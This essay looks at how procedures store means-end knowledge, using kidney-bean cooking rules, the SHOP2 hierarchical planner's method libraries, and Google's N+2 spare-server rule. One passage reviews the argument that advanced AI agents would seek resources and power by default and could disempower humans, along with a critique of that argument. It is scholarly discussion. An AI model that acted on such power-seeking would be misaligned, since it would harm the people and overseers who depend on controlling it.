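# Means-end knowledge stored in procedures, runbooks and planning method libraries

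## Stored procedures and the reasoning behind them

A stored procedure is a written or coded set of steps that people or machines can reuse without working them out again. Examples include recipes, checklists, the operating rules of a nuclear plant, and the routines that a planning program looks up for familiar tasks. Someone who follows a stored procedure can reach a goal reliably with little idea of why the steps work. Philosophers and computer scientists also study *means-end reasoning*, in which an agent instead starts from a goal and works out what would bring it about. The two must be connected, since someone or something had to arrive at the steps before anyone could store them. It is less clear where the reasoning about the goal takes place once the procedure is in use.

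A procedure can work for someone who doesn't know why it works. A few weeks after making chili, a cook wrote to *Chow Line*, Ohio State University Extension's food-advice column, to ask whether it had really been necessary to boil the dried kidney beans after soaking them. The cook had boiled them because a sister said it would keep them from making anyone sick. The meal harmed nobody, though the cook knew nothing about phytohaemagglutinin, the toxic protein in red kidney beans that makes boiling necessary. As few as four or five raw beans can cause severe vomiting within hours. The *Bad Bug Book*, the US Food and Drug Administration's handbook on foodborne illness, lists 20,000 to 70,000 units of the toxin in raw beans and 200 to 400 in fully cooked beans.

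### Means, ends and live reasoners

In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Jonathan Way defines instrumental rationality as taking the necessary and effective means to one's ends. Somebody who decides to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing. One much-discussed principle forbids intending an end and failing to take a step one believes is necessary for it. If that belief amounts to knowledge, it is *means-end knowledge*, which is knowledge that doing one thing serves to bring about another. The chili cook got such knowledge from a sister. A cook who finds "boil for ten minutes" in a recipe with no explanation may have none, and may believe only that boiling comes after draining.

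A *live reasoner* is a person or program that works out, at the time of acting, which means serve the end. This can take some judgement. Way points out that flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but a roundabout route may still be the sensible choice for someone who could visit friends along it. A live reasoner can take that possibility into account when choosing a route, whereas printed directions to the airport reflect it only if their writer thought of it.

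Live reasoning also takes time, which explains much of the appeal of storing its results. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) observed that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind the deliberation. In their design for a rational agent, a plan library holds recipes, and a separate means-end reasoner reasons live. For example, once the agent has decided to read a certain book today, the reasoner proposes borrowing or buying a copy. They describe the library as the agent's beliefs about which actions would achieve which effects under which conditions. This is close to a definition of means-end knowledge in general, and it doesn't refer to reasoning, though in their design the beliefs still belong to an agent that reasons.

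Some builders of software agents rely more heavily on the library. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) recounts that composing plans from first principles may be too slow for systems with tight deadlines, and that many researchers have turned to plans that programmers write in advance. Such an agent may still choose among its plans, but the knowledge that a given plan leads to a given result came from a person, who may since have left the company.

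### Why spare resources serve so many ends

An *instrumental subgoal* is something sought because it helps reach a further goal. Many subgoals are specific to one goal. Draining a pot of beans, for example, is rarely useful for anything except making a meal. Other subgoals, such as having money and free time, help with almost anything a person might want to do next, including things the person has not thought of yet. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain subgoals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so an observer who does not know an agent's final goals can still guess some of what it will seek.

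Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the idea a mathematical form. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy open to it at a point $t$ yields a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the outcomes; call the set of these lotteries $L(t)$. A utility function $u$ expresses the agent's final goals by giving every outcome a number between 0 and 1. The value of standing at $t$ is then the best that the agent can expect from there:

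$$u(t)=\max_{l\in L(t)} u(l)$$

Tarsney models ignorance of the goals by drawing $u$ at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another. Roughly, a subgoal counts as convergent if an agent with goals drawn this way is more likely than not to pursue it.

The formula shows why reserves do well. Suppose point $A$ leaves open every lottery that point $B$ does, and others too. Adding options cannot lower the maximum, so $u(A)$ is at least $u(B)$ whatever the agent wants. Spare resources put an agent at $A$ if it gives up nothing to get them. Usually it has to give something up, and then neither set contains the other. For example, keeping money in the bank leaves open different options from spending it on a car, and which is better depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves a general version of this limit, that no convergent subgoal, including power, can rank all the options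 an agent might face. He expects convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

The idea also underlies a worry in AI safety. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, summarizes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to gain computing power and amass resources, with harmful side effects even if their goals were harmless. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI safety and governance, repeats the stock example of an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, but which would still have reasons to acquire unlimited physical resources.

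*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes Joe Carlsmith's argument that people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, will find aligned ones much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy, and will lose control to some that seek power. Thorstad replies that a resource can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and that agents can pursue it without disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

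The dispute is mostly about artificial agents that Tarsney describes, very roughly, as systems that have goals and beliefs about the world and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Thorstad remarks that this may not be a good model of artificial agents, but he sets the point aside. In the usual account, then, the agent itself reasons from the goal to the resource. A company that runs computer services can arrive at the same subgoal through a standing rule to keep spare servers, which staff can apply without asking what the spares are for. The staff don't need to weigh anything when they apply the rule, so any scruple that ought to limit the reserve has to come from whoever wrote the rule or can change it. The same could hold for an AI agent that loads a skill file, a package of instructions for some kind of task. If a rule can store the knowledge that resources help, a search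 for agents that reason about their goals may miss some resource-seeking.

### Steps, conditions and rationale

Every procedure contains steps. For dried beans, the FDA handbook lists a soak of at least five hours, a change of water, and a brisk boil of at least ten minutes. A procedure may also contain conditions for using the steps. Illinois Extension (2024) advises that canned kidney beans need no further boiling because the manufacturer has already cooked them. A procedure may also give the *rationale*, or the reason for a step. The rationale for boiling the beans is that it destroys the toxin. People often leave out the conditions and the rationale, and a procedure can work for a long time without them.

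The missing reasoning starts to matter when a cook wants to do something the steps do not cover. For example, several hours in a slow cooker may not be a safe substitute for ten minutes on the stove. In studies that the FDA cites, casseroles in slow cookers often got no hotter than 75°C, and heating the beans to 80°C may raise their toxicity fivefold. A cook who knows about the toxin at least has a reason to ask how hot the pot gets. A cook who also has the toxin figures can work out that white kidney beans need boiling too. They contain about a third as much toxin as red ones, but that is still some 7,000 to 23,000 units, compared with a few hundred in a properly cooked red bean.

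The reason for boiling the beans also explains a discrepancy between recipes. Ohio State University Extension specifies thirty minutes of boiling, while the FDA handbook specifies ten. Ten minutes at boiling point destroys the toxin, and the longer time ensures that the beans themselves stay that hot for long enough. Someone who knew only the two times could not choose between them, except perhaps by picking the longer one to be safe.

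Regulators sometimes deliberately keep the reasons separate from the steps. Anyone who applies to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must propose technical specifications, which set the plant's operating limits and conditions, and must summarize the reasons for most of them. Under eCFR's *Technical specifications*, however, these reasons "shall not become part of the technical specifications". They stay in the application, where an engineer who wants to change a limit can presumably look them up.

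Elsewhere the reasons get lost. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe how organisations turn experience into routines, which outlast the people who follow them and preserve "the lessons, but not the history". According to *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), published by the software company Cognitect, a newcomer who meets an old design decision without its rationale can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. The newcomer may keep a decision that no longer suits the context, or undo one that met a requirement nobody has tested yet. Cognitect therefore has developers write a page or two on each important decision, recording the circumstances behind it and its consequences, including unwelcome ones.

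### Where the end can sit

A procedure can serve an end that the procedure itself does not represent. A recipe may omit the line "to make the beans safe to eat", but the user may still have that end in mind, as the chili cook did. The *author*, meaning whoever or whatever worked out the steps, may also have had it in mind. For the beans, the author was apparently the British public health laboratory service, which recommended the steps. The end may also belong to whoever or whatever judges the results and keeps or drops the procedure, such as a family that gives up a recipe after it makes them ill, even if they don't know why the beans were harmful.

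Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a bottle cap to show that a thing can have a purpose without having a goal of its own. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it was the designer who searched for a way to do that. An optimizer, in their sense, searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so good results alone don't show that it is one. A recipe on a card, like the bottle cap, does no searching. Its success is evidence that someone or something once sorted good steps from bad, but doesn't show who did so or how.

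The sorting may not involve anyone who understood the steps. Hubinger and colleagues, in what they stress is only an analogy, say that most organisms, such as plants, do not try to achieve anything but carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Levitt and March report that people in organisations become more likely to use a routine after it coincides with meeting a target, and less likely after a failure. This can teach them the wrong thing, because when targets are very low, almost any routine succeeds and the organisation grows attached to whatever it happened to be doing. The economist Friedrich Hayek was more positive. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he wrote that people constantly use "formulas, symbols, and rules whose meaning we do not understand", and so draw on knowledge that they do not individually possess. His main example was the price system, which has no single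 author and which, on his account, people stumbled upon without understanding it.

A *goal-representing component* is a part of a system that holds the overall goal in a form that guides the choice of means. The title on a recipe card names a goal, but it doesn't meet this definition if the cook would boil the beans the same way without it. In the agent that Bratman and colleagues designed, the intention to read a certain book directs the search for ways of getting it, and without that intention the agent would have nothing to search for.

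### Three questions to ask of a procedure

Three questions apply these distinctions to a particular procedure:

1. What represents the end: the procedure, its user, its author, or whatever judges the results?
2. Who or what worked out the means?
3. What happens when circumstances change?

The answers can differ. The chili cook had the end in mind but had worked out none of the means. A technician might apply a rule without having either the end or the reasoning in mind, and still do exactly what an expert would do.

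The difference often shows when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to run mazes in which every door is red. An agent that heads for doors behaves the same there as one that heads for red things, and an observer can tell them apart only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Likewise, a toxicologist and a cook following a recipe card look much the same in a kitchen until they have to use a slow cooker.

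Live reasoners do not respond to every change either. Bratman and colleagues wanted an agent's plans to resist reconsideration, since an agent that rethought its plans at every surprise would get little use out of them. They added a mechanism that encodes the conditions for reopening a settled plan. The agent deliberates constantly if the mechanism is too sensitive, and carries on when it should have stopped if it is not sensitive enough. The designer has to choose the conditions beforehand, so the mechanism is something like a small stored procedure inside the reasoner. The American reactor rules in the eCFR contain a cruder version of this mechanism. If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review the cause, and wait for the commission's permission before restarting it.

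## The SHOP2 planner and its library of methods

SHOP2 (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner 2) is a planning program that computer scientists at the University of Maryland built to work from stored procedures. For it to plan deliveries, for example, a programmer must first write down the usual ways of making one. SHOP2 then combines these into a plan for particular packages and trucks. Everything it uses is in its code and input files, so anyone can search them for the goal, which is harder to do with a cook or a company.

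### Planning towards a goal

Much planning research starts from a design with an explicit goal. In *classical planning*, a *state* is the set of facts that currently hold. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts that it adds or deletes. A problem consists of the possible facts, the actions, an initial state and a *goal formula*, which is a condition that the final state has to satisfy. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, give the example of a person locked in at home who wants to be outside with the keys. A planner can find the plan (get the keys, unlock the door, leave) by trying actions whose preconditions hold, working out the state that each would produce, and stopping when it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. In symbols, taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives

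$$s'=(s\setminus \text{del}(a))\cup \text{add}(a)$$

and a plan succeeds if the goal facts $G$ are all in the last state.

This planner is a live reasoner, and the goal formula is a goal-representing component, since a different formula would make the same search stop somewhere else. However, the search can be very large. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that a haulage problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations has 45 million possible loading actions alone. Automatic rules of thumb can steer the search, but planners without further guidance may still consider many actions that no haulier would.

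### Planning by breaking down tasks

*Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning* supplies that guidance in advance. Its problems contain *tasks*, which are activities such as delivering a package. The planner can carry out a *primitive* task directly with an action, and has to break a *compound* task into smaller ones. A *method* is a stored rule for doing so. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, use a standard definition with four parts:

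$$m=(\text{head}(m),\ \text{task}(m),\ \text{pre}(m),\ \text{subtasks}(m))$$

A method's head gives its name and parameters, such as the package and the truck. Its task is the compound task it breaks down, its preconditions are the facts that must hold for it to apply, and its subtasks replace the task. SHOP2 merges the head and the task by using the task as the head. Several methods can break down the same task under different conditions.

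A planning *domain* is a pair $\Sigma=(\Sigma_c,M)$, where $\Sigma_c$ contains the same kind of actions as in classical planning and $M$ is the set of methods. A *problem* is a triple $P=(\Sigma,s_0,T)$, where $s_0$ is the initial state and $T$ is a list of tasks. The problem contains no goal formula. A plan solves the problem if the planner can produce it by breaking down the tasks in $T$ and each action can be executed when the plan reaches it.

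SHOP2 never compares the final state with a desired one. If a programmer forgot to end a delivery method with unloading, SHOP2 would return a plan that left the package on the truck and count the task as done. A classical planner with the goal "package at the shop, off the truck" would reject that plan.

SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, was disqualified from two domains at a planning competition in 2000. Nau, Au and colleagues (2011) recount in *SHOP2* that the team had written its domain descriptions by hand and made mistakes in these two, which led SHOP to find incorrect solutions. The team could prove that the planning procedure gives correct plans for the methods and actions it receives, but such a proof could not show that those methods and actions described the right problem. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program to translate the competition's actions, which gave them a correct starting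 point, and then added the methods by hand.

### How SHOP2 builds a plan

SHOP2 receives a state, a set of tasks and a domain. It then repeats a short loop:

1. It looks for tasks that do not have to wait for any other task. If no tasks remain at all, it returns the plan.
2. It picks one of the tasks that are ready.
3. If the task is primitive, SHOP2 looks for a matching action whose preconditions hold in the current state. It updates the state with the action's effects, adds the action to the plan and crosses off the task.
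4. If the task is compound, SHOP2 looks for methods that match it and whose preconditions hold. It picks one and puts the subtasks in the task's place. Whatever had to wait for the old task now has to wait for all the subtasks, and SHOP2 starts on one of these next.
5. If nothing fits the task, this line of search has failed. SHOP2 backtracks to an earlier choice and tries an alternative.

SHOP2 plans steps in the order in which they will be carried out. It therefore always has the state its plan has reached so far, and can do arithmetic on quantities in that state, such as the amount of fuel in a tank. Many older HTN planners left the order of steps open for longer, so they had to work with less certain information about the state.

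### A full tank for a short trip

Suppose a haulage firm has the following method in its library:

```
Method:         deliver-by-truck
Task:           deliver the package to the shop
Preconditions:  package at depot, truck at depot
Subtasks:       fill the tank
                load the package
                drive to the shop
                unload the package
```

The tank holds 80 litres and contains 10. Driving to the shop uses 30 litres, so its precondition is that the tank contains at least 30. Filling the tank brings it to 80. The domain also has a top-up action that adds 10 litres, but no method uses it. SHOP2 receives a single task, to deliver the package.

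| Pass | Task | What SHOP2 does | Fuel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliver the package | Replaces it with the four subtasks | 10 litres |
| 2 | Fill the tank | Adds the action to the plan | 80 litres |
| 3 | Load the package | Adds the action to the plan | 80 litres |
| 4 | Drive to the shop | Adds the action to the plan | 50 litres |
| 5 | Unload the package | Adds the action to the plan | 50 litres |

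On the sixth pass no tasks remain, and SHOP2 returns a four-step plan. The truck takes on 70 litres when 20 would have been enough, so it arrives with 50 to spare.

The firm may have had a good reason for this. Perhaps trucks used to run out of fuel in traffic, and the manager decided that they should always leave with a full tank. In that case the manager knew that spare fuel helps get packages delivered when a trip goes wrong, and treated it as an instrumental subgoal. The library contains the resulting step but not the reason for it, so SHOP2 would plan the same way if the manager had merely liked full tanks.

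In the 2002 competition, SHOP2's library for ZenoTravel, a problem about flying passengers between cities, had a less wasteful version of this. According to the listing Nau and colleagues published, a plane flies at once if it has more than enough fuel for the distance and otherwise refuels first. Refuelling always fills the plane to capacity, even if it is only slightly short. But this rule is part of the refuelling action, which the team translated from the competition's own description of the problem, so a planner with an explicit goal would also have had to fill the tank.

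### When the depot rations fuel

Now suppose the depot may sell each truck only 40 litres a day, and someone adds this limit to the preconditions for filling and topping up. On the second pass, SHOP2 finds that filling the tank would take 70 litres, which is over the limit. It backtracks, but the library has no other method for delivering the package, so it reports failure.

A legal plan still exists: top up twice, load, drive and unload. A classical planner that can handle numbers could find it by search, given the same actions and the goal of having the package at the shop. SHOP2 does not find it because no method leads to the top-up action. As Nau and colleagues explain, SHOP2 searches only what its methods can reach. The competition's other two planners with hand-written knowledge, TLPlan and TALPlanner, used rules about which states to avoid and could search all the others.

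The classical planner's plan also has a weakness, because its truck reaches the shop with an empty tank. Classical planning assumes that only the planner's own actions change anything and that each action has one predictable outcome, so there are no traffic jams and no reason to keep fuel in reserve. If the manager's rule came from experience on the road, it stored knowledge that this planner could not have worked out from its goal and its actions. The method fails under rationing, but in ordinary times it may protect the firm better than the search does.

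An explicit goal does not always prevent the surplus either. Before rationing, a classical planner that looked for the plan with the fewest steps would also have filled the tank, because one fill takes fewer steps than two top-ups. It would have bought only 20 litres if the problem had counted fuel as a cost. With a daily limit of 75 litres, both SHOP2 and the step-counting planner would still buy 70, however badly other drivers needed the fuel. If nobody had entered the limit, either program could have returned an illegal plan.

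Programmers usually fix this by writing a second method that buys only the fuel the trip requires. Another fix is to let the planner add steps from outside the library. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (Xiao, Wan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for sending a package by truck, plane and truck. The method fails if the plane is at another airport, but works once a planner inserts a flight to bring the plane over. Insertion would not help the haulage firm, because it keeps every step of the original method, including the tank-filling step that needs to be removed.

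Even in the plane example, it is hard to tell which method was at fault, because the extra flight could belong to either the method for air transport or the one for shipping between cities. Xiao and colleagues note that incomplete methods are difficult to identify when nobody has stated what each compound task is supposed to achieve. Their program instead ranks the methods by how likely they are to lack steps, based on how confident the experts are in each.

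### The 2002 planning competition

The third International Planning Competition, held in Toulouse in 2002, tested fourteen planners on transport problems, satellite observations, Mars rovers and other domains. Eleven planners were fully automated and worked only from the description of each problem. SHOP2, TLPlan and TALPlanner also used knowledge that their teams had written by hand for each domain. The organisers prepared 508 problems for the automated planners and 904 for the other three, including sets of larger ones. Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report the results, which include the following:

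| Planner | Hand-written knowledge | Attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Methods | 904 | 899 |
| TLPlan | Rules about states to avoid | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | Rules about states to avoid | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | None | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | None | 508 | 331 |
| FF | None | 284 | 237 |

SHOP2 solved more problems than any other planner and won one of the top four awards. Nau and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which planners with hand-written knowledge quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than automated planners typically could. They add that with such knowledge, solution time sometimes grows polynomially with the size of the problem instead of exponentially.

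The size of the advantage in 2002 is less certain. Long and Fox write that the large problems were beyond all the automated planners, but according to a note to their own table, FF tried 76 problems intended for the hand-coded planners and solved 70 of them. These are in addition to the 284 in the table above. A good automatic search could therefore solve some of the larger problems.

Hand-written knowledge made planners faster. In every comparison Long and Fox made between the best planners with and without it, the planner with it was consistently faster. SHOP2 was usually slower than TLPlan and TALPlanner, and fell further behind both as problems got harder, so the results don't show that methods are the best form for this knowledge. The knowledge also didn't consistently improve the plans. On one set of problems with simple timings, LPG's plans were consistently better than TLPlan's. The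 comparisons between the two kinds of planner covered only the smaller problems that both attempted, so they don't show how the two kinds compare on larger ones.

One set of satellite problems shows what a human author can contribute. The stated goals were almost trivial, such as having each satellite point at a certain target at the end, but the organisers scored plans by how much data the satellites collected on the way. FF met the stated goals in as few steps as it could and collected no data. SHOP2 and TLPlan collected far more than either automated planner that tried the problems, and Long and Fox attributed this to the human engineers' knowledge. FF searched only for ways to satisfy its goal formula, whereas the people who wrote SHOP2's methods had also read the scoring rule.

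### Who worked out the means

One objection to these results is that they measure the programmers' intelligence rather than the planner's. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, report that SHOP's disqualification in 2000 led to a dispute over whether giving a planner such knowledge was cheating. They concede that HTN methods are likely to contain more of the solution than classical planning allows for, and describe SHOP's methods as possibly "algorithmic-like". If a programmer has already worked out how to deliver packages, the planner seems to do little more than fill in the names.

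Long and Fox also write that when a hand-coded planner does well, it is impossible to separate the planner's contribution from that of the rules. They had hoped to measure how much work the rules took but found no useful way to do it. The problems came out over about two months, and the teams had to study each domain, guess at good rules and test them in intense sessions. At least one competitor said that the results would have been significantly worse with less time to prepare. Nau and colleagues say they spent "a great deal of effort" on their methods.

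The usual view is that methods record a field's standard operating procedures, with the programmer writing down what hauliers or evacuation planners already do. Nau and colleagues say that most practitioners of HTN planning would consider methods closer to how users think about problems than a list of separate actions. Their team found it relatively straightforward to describe a complicated transport domain, UM-Translog-2, using tasks and methods, but took several months to express it in the planning competition's language of actions and goals.

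This reply is stronger for practical applications than for the competition. SHOP's descendants helped to plan evacuations, a field with established procedures that a programmer could collect from experts. ZenoTravel was a made-up benchmark with no such procedures, so the SHOP2 team had to devise a good strategy itself. The competition is therefore mostly evidence of how much a planner can do with a strategy its programmers have just worked out.

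SHOP2 did not work out in either case that flying a plane to a passenger's city helps the passenger to travel. According to the reply, the credit belongs not to the programmer but to the field, whose practitioners may have learned its procedures over decades and may no longer remember all the reasons for them. Either way, people had to write the library. Xiao and colleagues observe that real logistics involves so many cases, such as weather delays, that experts find it difficult and slow to write complete methods for all of them. Programs, including language models, have since written methods too, but people wrote the ones that SHOP2 used in Toulouse.

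### What SHOP2 works out for itself

SHOP2 still has to do much of the reasoning while it plans. A method for delivering a package usually does not specify which truck to use, so SHOP2 has to find one that meets the preconditions. In an example from Nau and colleagues, it has to deliver two packages with two trucks. After it dispatches the first truck, an action marks that truck as taken, so SHOP2 picks the other truck for the second package. SHOP2 also chooses between methods, interleaves the steps of separate tasks and backtracks from dead ends.

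It can rank its options too. In ZenoTravel a plane can fly slowly or quickly, and the fast flight burns more fuel. SHOP2's library estimates the cost of each flight as

$$\text{cost}=k\,w_t+w_f\,d\,b$$

where $d$ is the distance, $b$ is the fuel burned per unit of distance, and $k$ is 1 if the plane can leave at once and 2 if it has to refuel first. The weights $w_t$ and $w_f$ come from the problem and express how much time and fuel matter in it. SHOP2 tries the cheapest option first, so a problem that puts more weight on fuel can lead it to choose a different plane or a slower flight.

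The same library contains facts about where each passenger wants to go, under the label "goal". One method uses them to avoid calling a plane away from a city where someone is still waiting to leave. So although SHOP2 has no goal formula, this library gives it information about ends that guides its choice of means. The haulage firm's library contains no such information. Whether an HTN planner has a component that represents goals therefore depends on its library, and one has to read the methods to find out.

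Nau and colleagues point out that HTN planning can express everything classical planning can and more, and that classical problems are usually easier to translate. A programmer could even add a method to the library that tries any possible action and repeats until some formula is true. SHOP2 would then search towards a goal like a classical planner, and would presumably be about as slow.

In practice, people who write method libraries try to leave the planner as little to search as they can. Nau and colleagues think that all three hand-coded planners in 2002 solved their problems without much backtracking because of what their teams had written. SHOP2 also has an option to keep searching for the lowest-cost plan, but its team never used it in an official trial. In preliminary tests without a time limit, the option was too slow on all but the smallest problems. With a time limit, it never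 significantly reduced plan costs across a whole set of problems. They suggest that one reason was that the methods were already so good.

### Libraries that store the goal with the plan

Other systems keep the goal in the library. The Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and colleagues developed at the research institute SRI International in the 1980s, stores each procedure with a condition for invoking it, usually a goal the procedure can achieve or an event that should trigger it. A haulage firm might file its routine under "the package is at the shop" instead of "deliver the package". The steps of a procedure are often goals themselves, and the system looks for a procedure to achieve each one when it reaches that step.

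The first label describes a state of the world, which the system can check, while the second names an activity. Rizzo and colleagues make the same distinction between *declarative* goals, which describe a desired state, and *procedural* goals, which are sets of steps to carry out. They count HTN tasks as procedural. An entry that pairs steps with the state they bring about is fairly pure means-end knowledge, much like the beliefs in the plan library that Bratman, Israel and Pollack designed.

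Storing the goal doesn't make the system work out the means, however. If the firm's only procedure for getting a package to the shop began with a full tank, it would fail under rationing, just as SHOP2 does. The stored goal would help the system find another procedure filed under the same goal, if there were one, but the system wouldn't generate a plan with two top-ups by itself.

An explicit goal is more useful for deciding when to stop. SHOP2's ZenoTravel library has a hand-written test for this: its first option for transporting a passenger is to do nothing if the passenger has already arrived. But SHOP2 makes the test while planning, and the world can change afterwards. Rizzo and colleagues built an agent that uses HTN planning to run a simulated rescue boat after a tsunami, where waves can knock survivors back into the sea. Each of the agent's goals has one condition for success and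 another for when the goal has become impossible. The agent checks both when events may have affected the goal, and drops the goal if either is true. If somebody else had already brought the package to the shop, a truck with such a condition could turn round halfway, whereas one following SHOP2's plan would drive on.

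## Google's rule for spare server capacity, and runbooks

Google has a rule about spare servers that resembles the haulage manager's rule about full tanks. It comes from *site reliability engineering* (SRE), Google's approach to keeping services such as Search and Gmail running. *Tenets of SRE* (Treynor Sloss, 2017) lists availability, monitoring, emergency response and capacity planning among an SRE team's duties. According to Google's *Software Engineering in SRE*, such a team should not have to grow in proportion to the service it runs. Its engineers therefore can't work out every machine order and every response to an alarm from scratch.

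Engineers can use a standing rule to order server capacity, and they have *runbooks* for alarms. A runbook is a set of written steps for operating a computer service or responding to a fault in it. Google usually calls runbooks playbooks, and Microsoft calls them troubleshooting guides.

### Two spare instances

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises engineers to prepare for a planned outage and an unplanned one happening at the same time. A service must therefore handle peak traffic while its two largest *instances*, or running copies, are unavailable. Google calls this "N + 2", where $N$ is the number of instances that can handle peak traffic.

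Suppose that a service receives up to 9,000 requests per second and that each instance can handle 1,000. The service needs nine instances, so its owner buys eleven, which is 22% more. Suppose also that each instance is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. An owner with only nine instances needs all of them to be up, and the chance of that is $0.99^9$, or about 91.4%. An owner with eleven can lose any two:

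$$P=\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{11}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{11-k}\approx 0.9998$$

The chance of having enough instances rises to 99.98%. Over a year, the time with fewer than nine running drops from about 32 days to about 80 minutes. One spare would have raised the chance to 99.6%.

In real services, planned outages are not random, because engineers choose when to do maintenance. One bad configuration file can also take down every instance at once, including the two spares. Google handles that risk separately, by applying each change to a small fraction of the service first.

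The rule also leaves open how to divide up the machines, which greatly affects the price. Quesada Torres and Colish (2020), in *SRE Best Practices for Capacity Management*, apply it to replicas, which are full copies of a service in different regions. Suppose a service has to handle 100 requests per second even after losing two replicas. With three replicas, each must be able to handle all 100 requests, so the owner pays for a capacity of 300. With five, any three must be able to share the work at about 34 each, so the total capacity is 170 and costs 57% as much.

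### A team that has only the rule

Imagine a team that knows the rule and the figure of 1,000 requests per instance, but not what the spares are for. Every quarter somebody looks up the forecast for peak traffic, divides it by 1,000, rounds up, adds two and orders whatever is missing. If traffic doubles twice, the orders come out as follows:

| Peak requests per second | Instances needed | Instances bought | Extra | Chance of having enough |
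|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 9 | 11 | 22% | 99.98% |
| 18,000 | 18 | 20 | 11% | 99.90% |
| 36,000 | 36 | 38 | 6% | 99.35% |

The team goes from 11 instances to 38 without anyone on it working out that spare capacity helps keep a service running. An observer who saw only the orders might think the team had reasoned its way to an instrumental subgoal. But nearly all the new machines serve new traffic, and the rule limits the reserve to two. This is far more limited than the stock example of an agent that calculates digits of pi and wants unlimited resources. The same calculation would also give a smaller number if traffic fell.

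The last column shows that two spares protect a large service less well than a small one, because three instances are more likely to be down at once when there are more of them. By the third row, the service has too few instances for more than two days a year. The team would probably miss this problem, and the rule wouldn't prompt them to buy a third spare because it contains no reliability target. Someone who knew that the aim was to have enough instances 99.9% of the time could calculate that a third spare brings the figure back up to 99.94%.

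Google's published wording keeps part of the rationale. It includes the two outages, one planned and one unplanned, and the goal of avoiding an unacceptable user experience. It omits how often outages happen, how much an hour of poor service costs, and why the rule does not provide for two unplanned outages during maintenance.

The detail it keeps is still useful. A team that could do all its maintenance at night, when traffic is far below the peak, would have a reason to ask whether it needs the second spare. Quesada Torres and Colish add some of the missing detail by describing what happens to the spares. Maintenance on one region takes the service from N + 2 to N + 1, and an unexpected fault in another region then takes it to N + 0. Users have not yet had an outage, but one more fault could cause one, so the engineers should fix the fault quickly or call off the maintenance. An engineer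 who knew only the number of spares, and not the reason for them, might lend an idle one to another team on a quiet day.

### Asking why until the reason comes back

Service owners at Google used to request a certain number of processor cores in a certain cluster, a large group of machines. Google writes that by the time a request reached the person dividing up the supply, the reasons for it were "long lost". That person could not tell whether a different cluster would do just as well.

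Google's remedy starts with asking service owners the reasons for their requests. An owner might first request 50 cores in clusters X, Y and Z. When asked why those three, the owner might accept any three clusters in the region. The reason for wanting three might be that the service has to meet demand in each region with N + 2 redundancy, and the reason for N + 2 might be that the service should be available 99.999% of the time. Each answer gives the planner more freedom, and after the last one it may turn out that N + 2 is not the best arrangement for this service.

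A program called Auxon does the planning. Owners enter requirements such as "N + 2 per continent", and Auxon combines them with forecasts of demand, the supply of machines and their prices. It then looks for the cheapest allocation that meets the requirements. When demand or supply changes, it computes a new plan.

Auxon is a live reasoner about which machines should go where. The owner's requirement is a goal-representing component, since a different requirement would lead to a different plan. But an owner who enters N + 2 has turned a means into an end, and Auxon will find the cheapest way to have two spares without checking whether two spares make the service as reliable as it needs to be. Google reports that services tend to gain most by moving to requirements of this kind, and that only particularly sophisticated services may aim for the level above.

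Unlike the rule alone, Auxon can also limit a service's reserve according to the priorities attached to owners' requirements. When machines are short, one service may have to go without a second spare so that another can have its first. At Google, this consideration for others comes from a ranking that people argue over beforehand and whose result each service's owner can see, whereas in the usual discussions of instrumental convergence it has to come from the agent's own values.

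### Load tests and old numbers

The team in the example relies on two stored numbers, the two spares and the 1,000 requests per instance. The second is more likely to go out of date because software changes constantly. Quesada Torres and Colish mention that a new requirement to encrypt traffic between servers can take up capacity that a service used to have.

Suppose that encryption cuts each instance from 1,000 requests per second to 800. The service now needs twelve instances to handle its peak of 9,000, so it should have fourteen. A team that still divides by 1,000 has eleven, which can handle only 8,800. It believes it has two spares, but it could not serve peak traffic even with every instance running. If an improvement instead raised each instance's capacity to 1,500, eight would be enough, including the two spares, and the team would be paying for three it didn't need.

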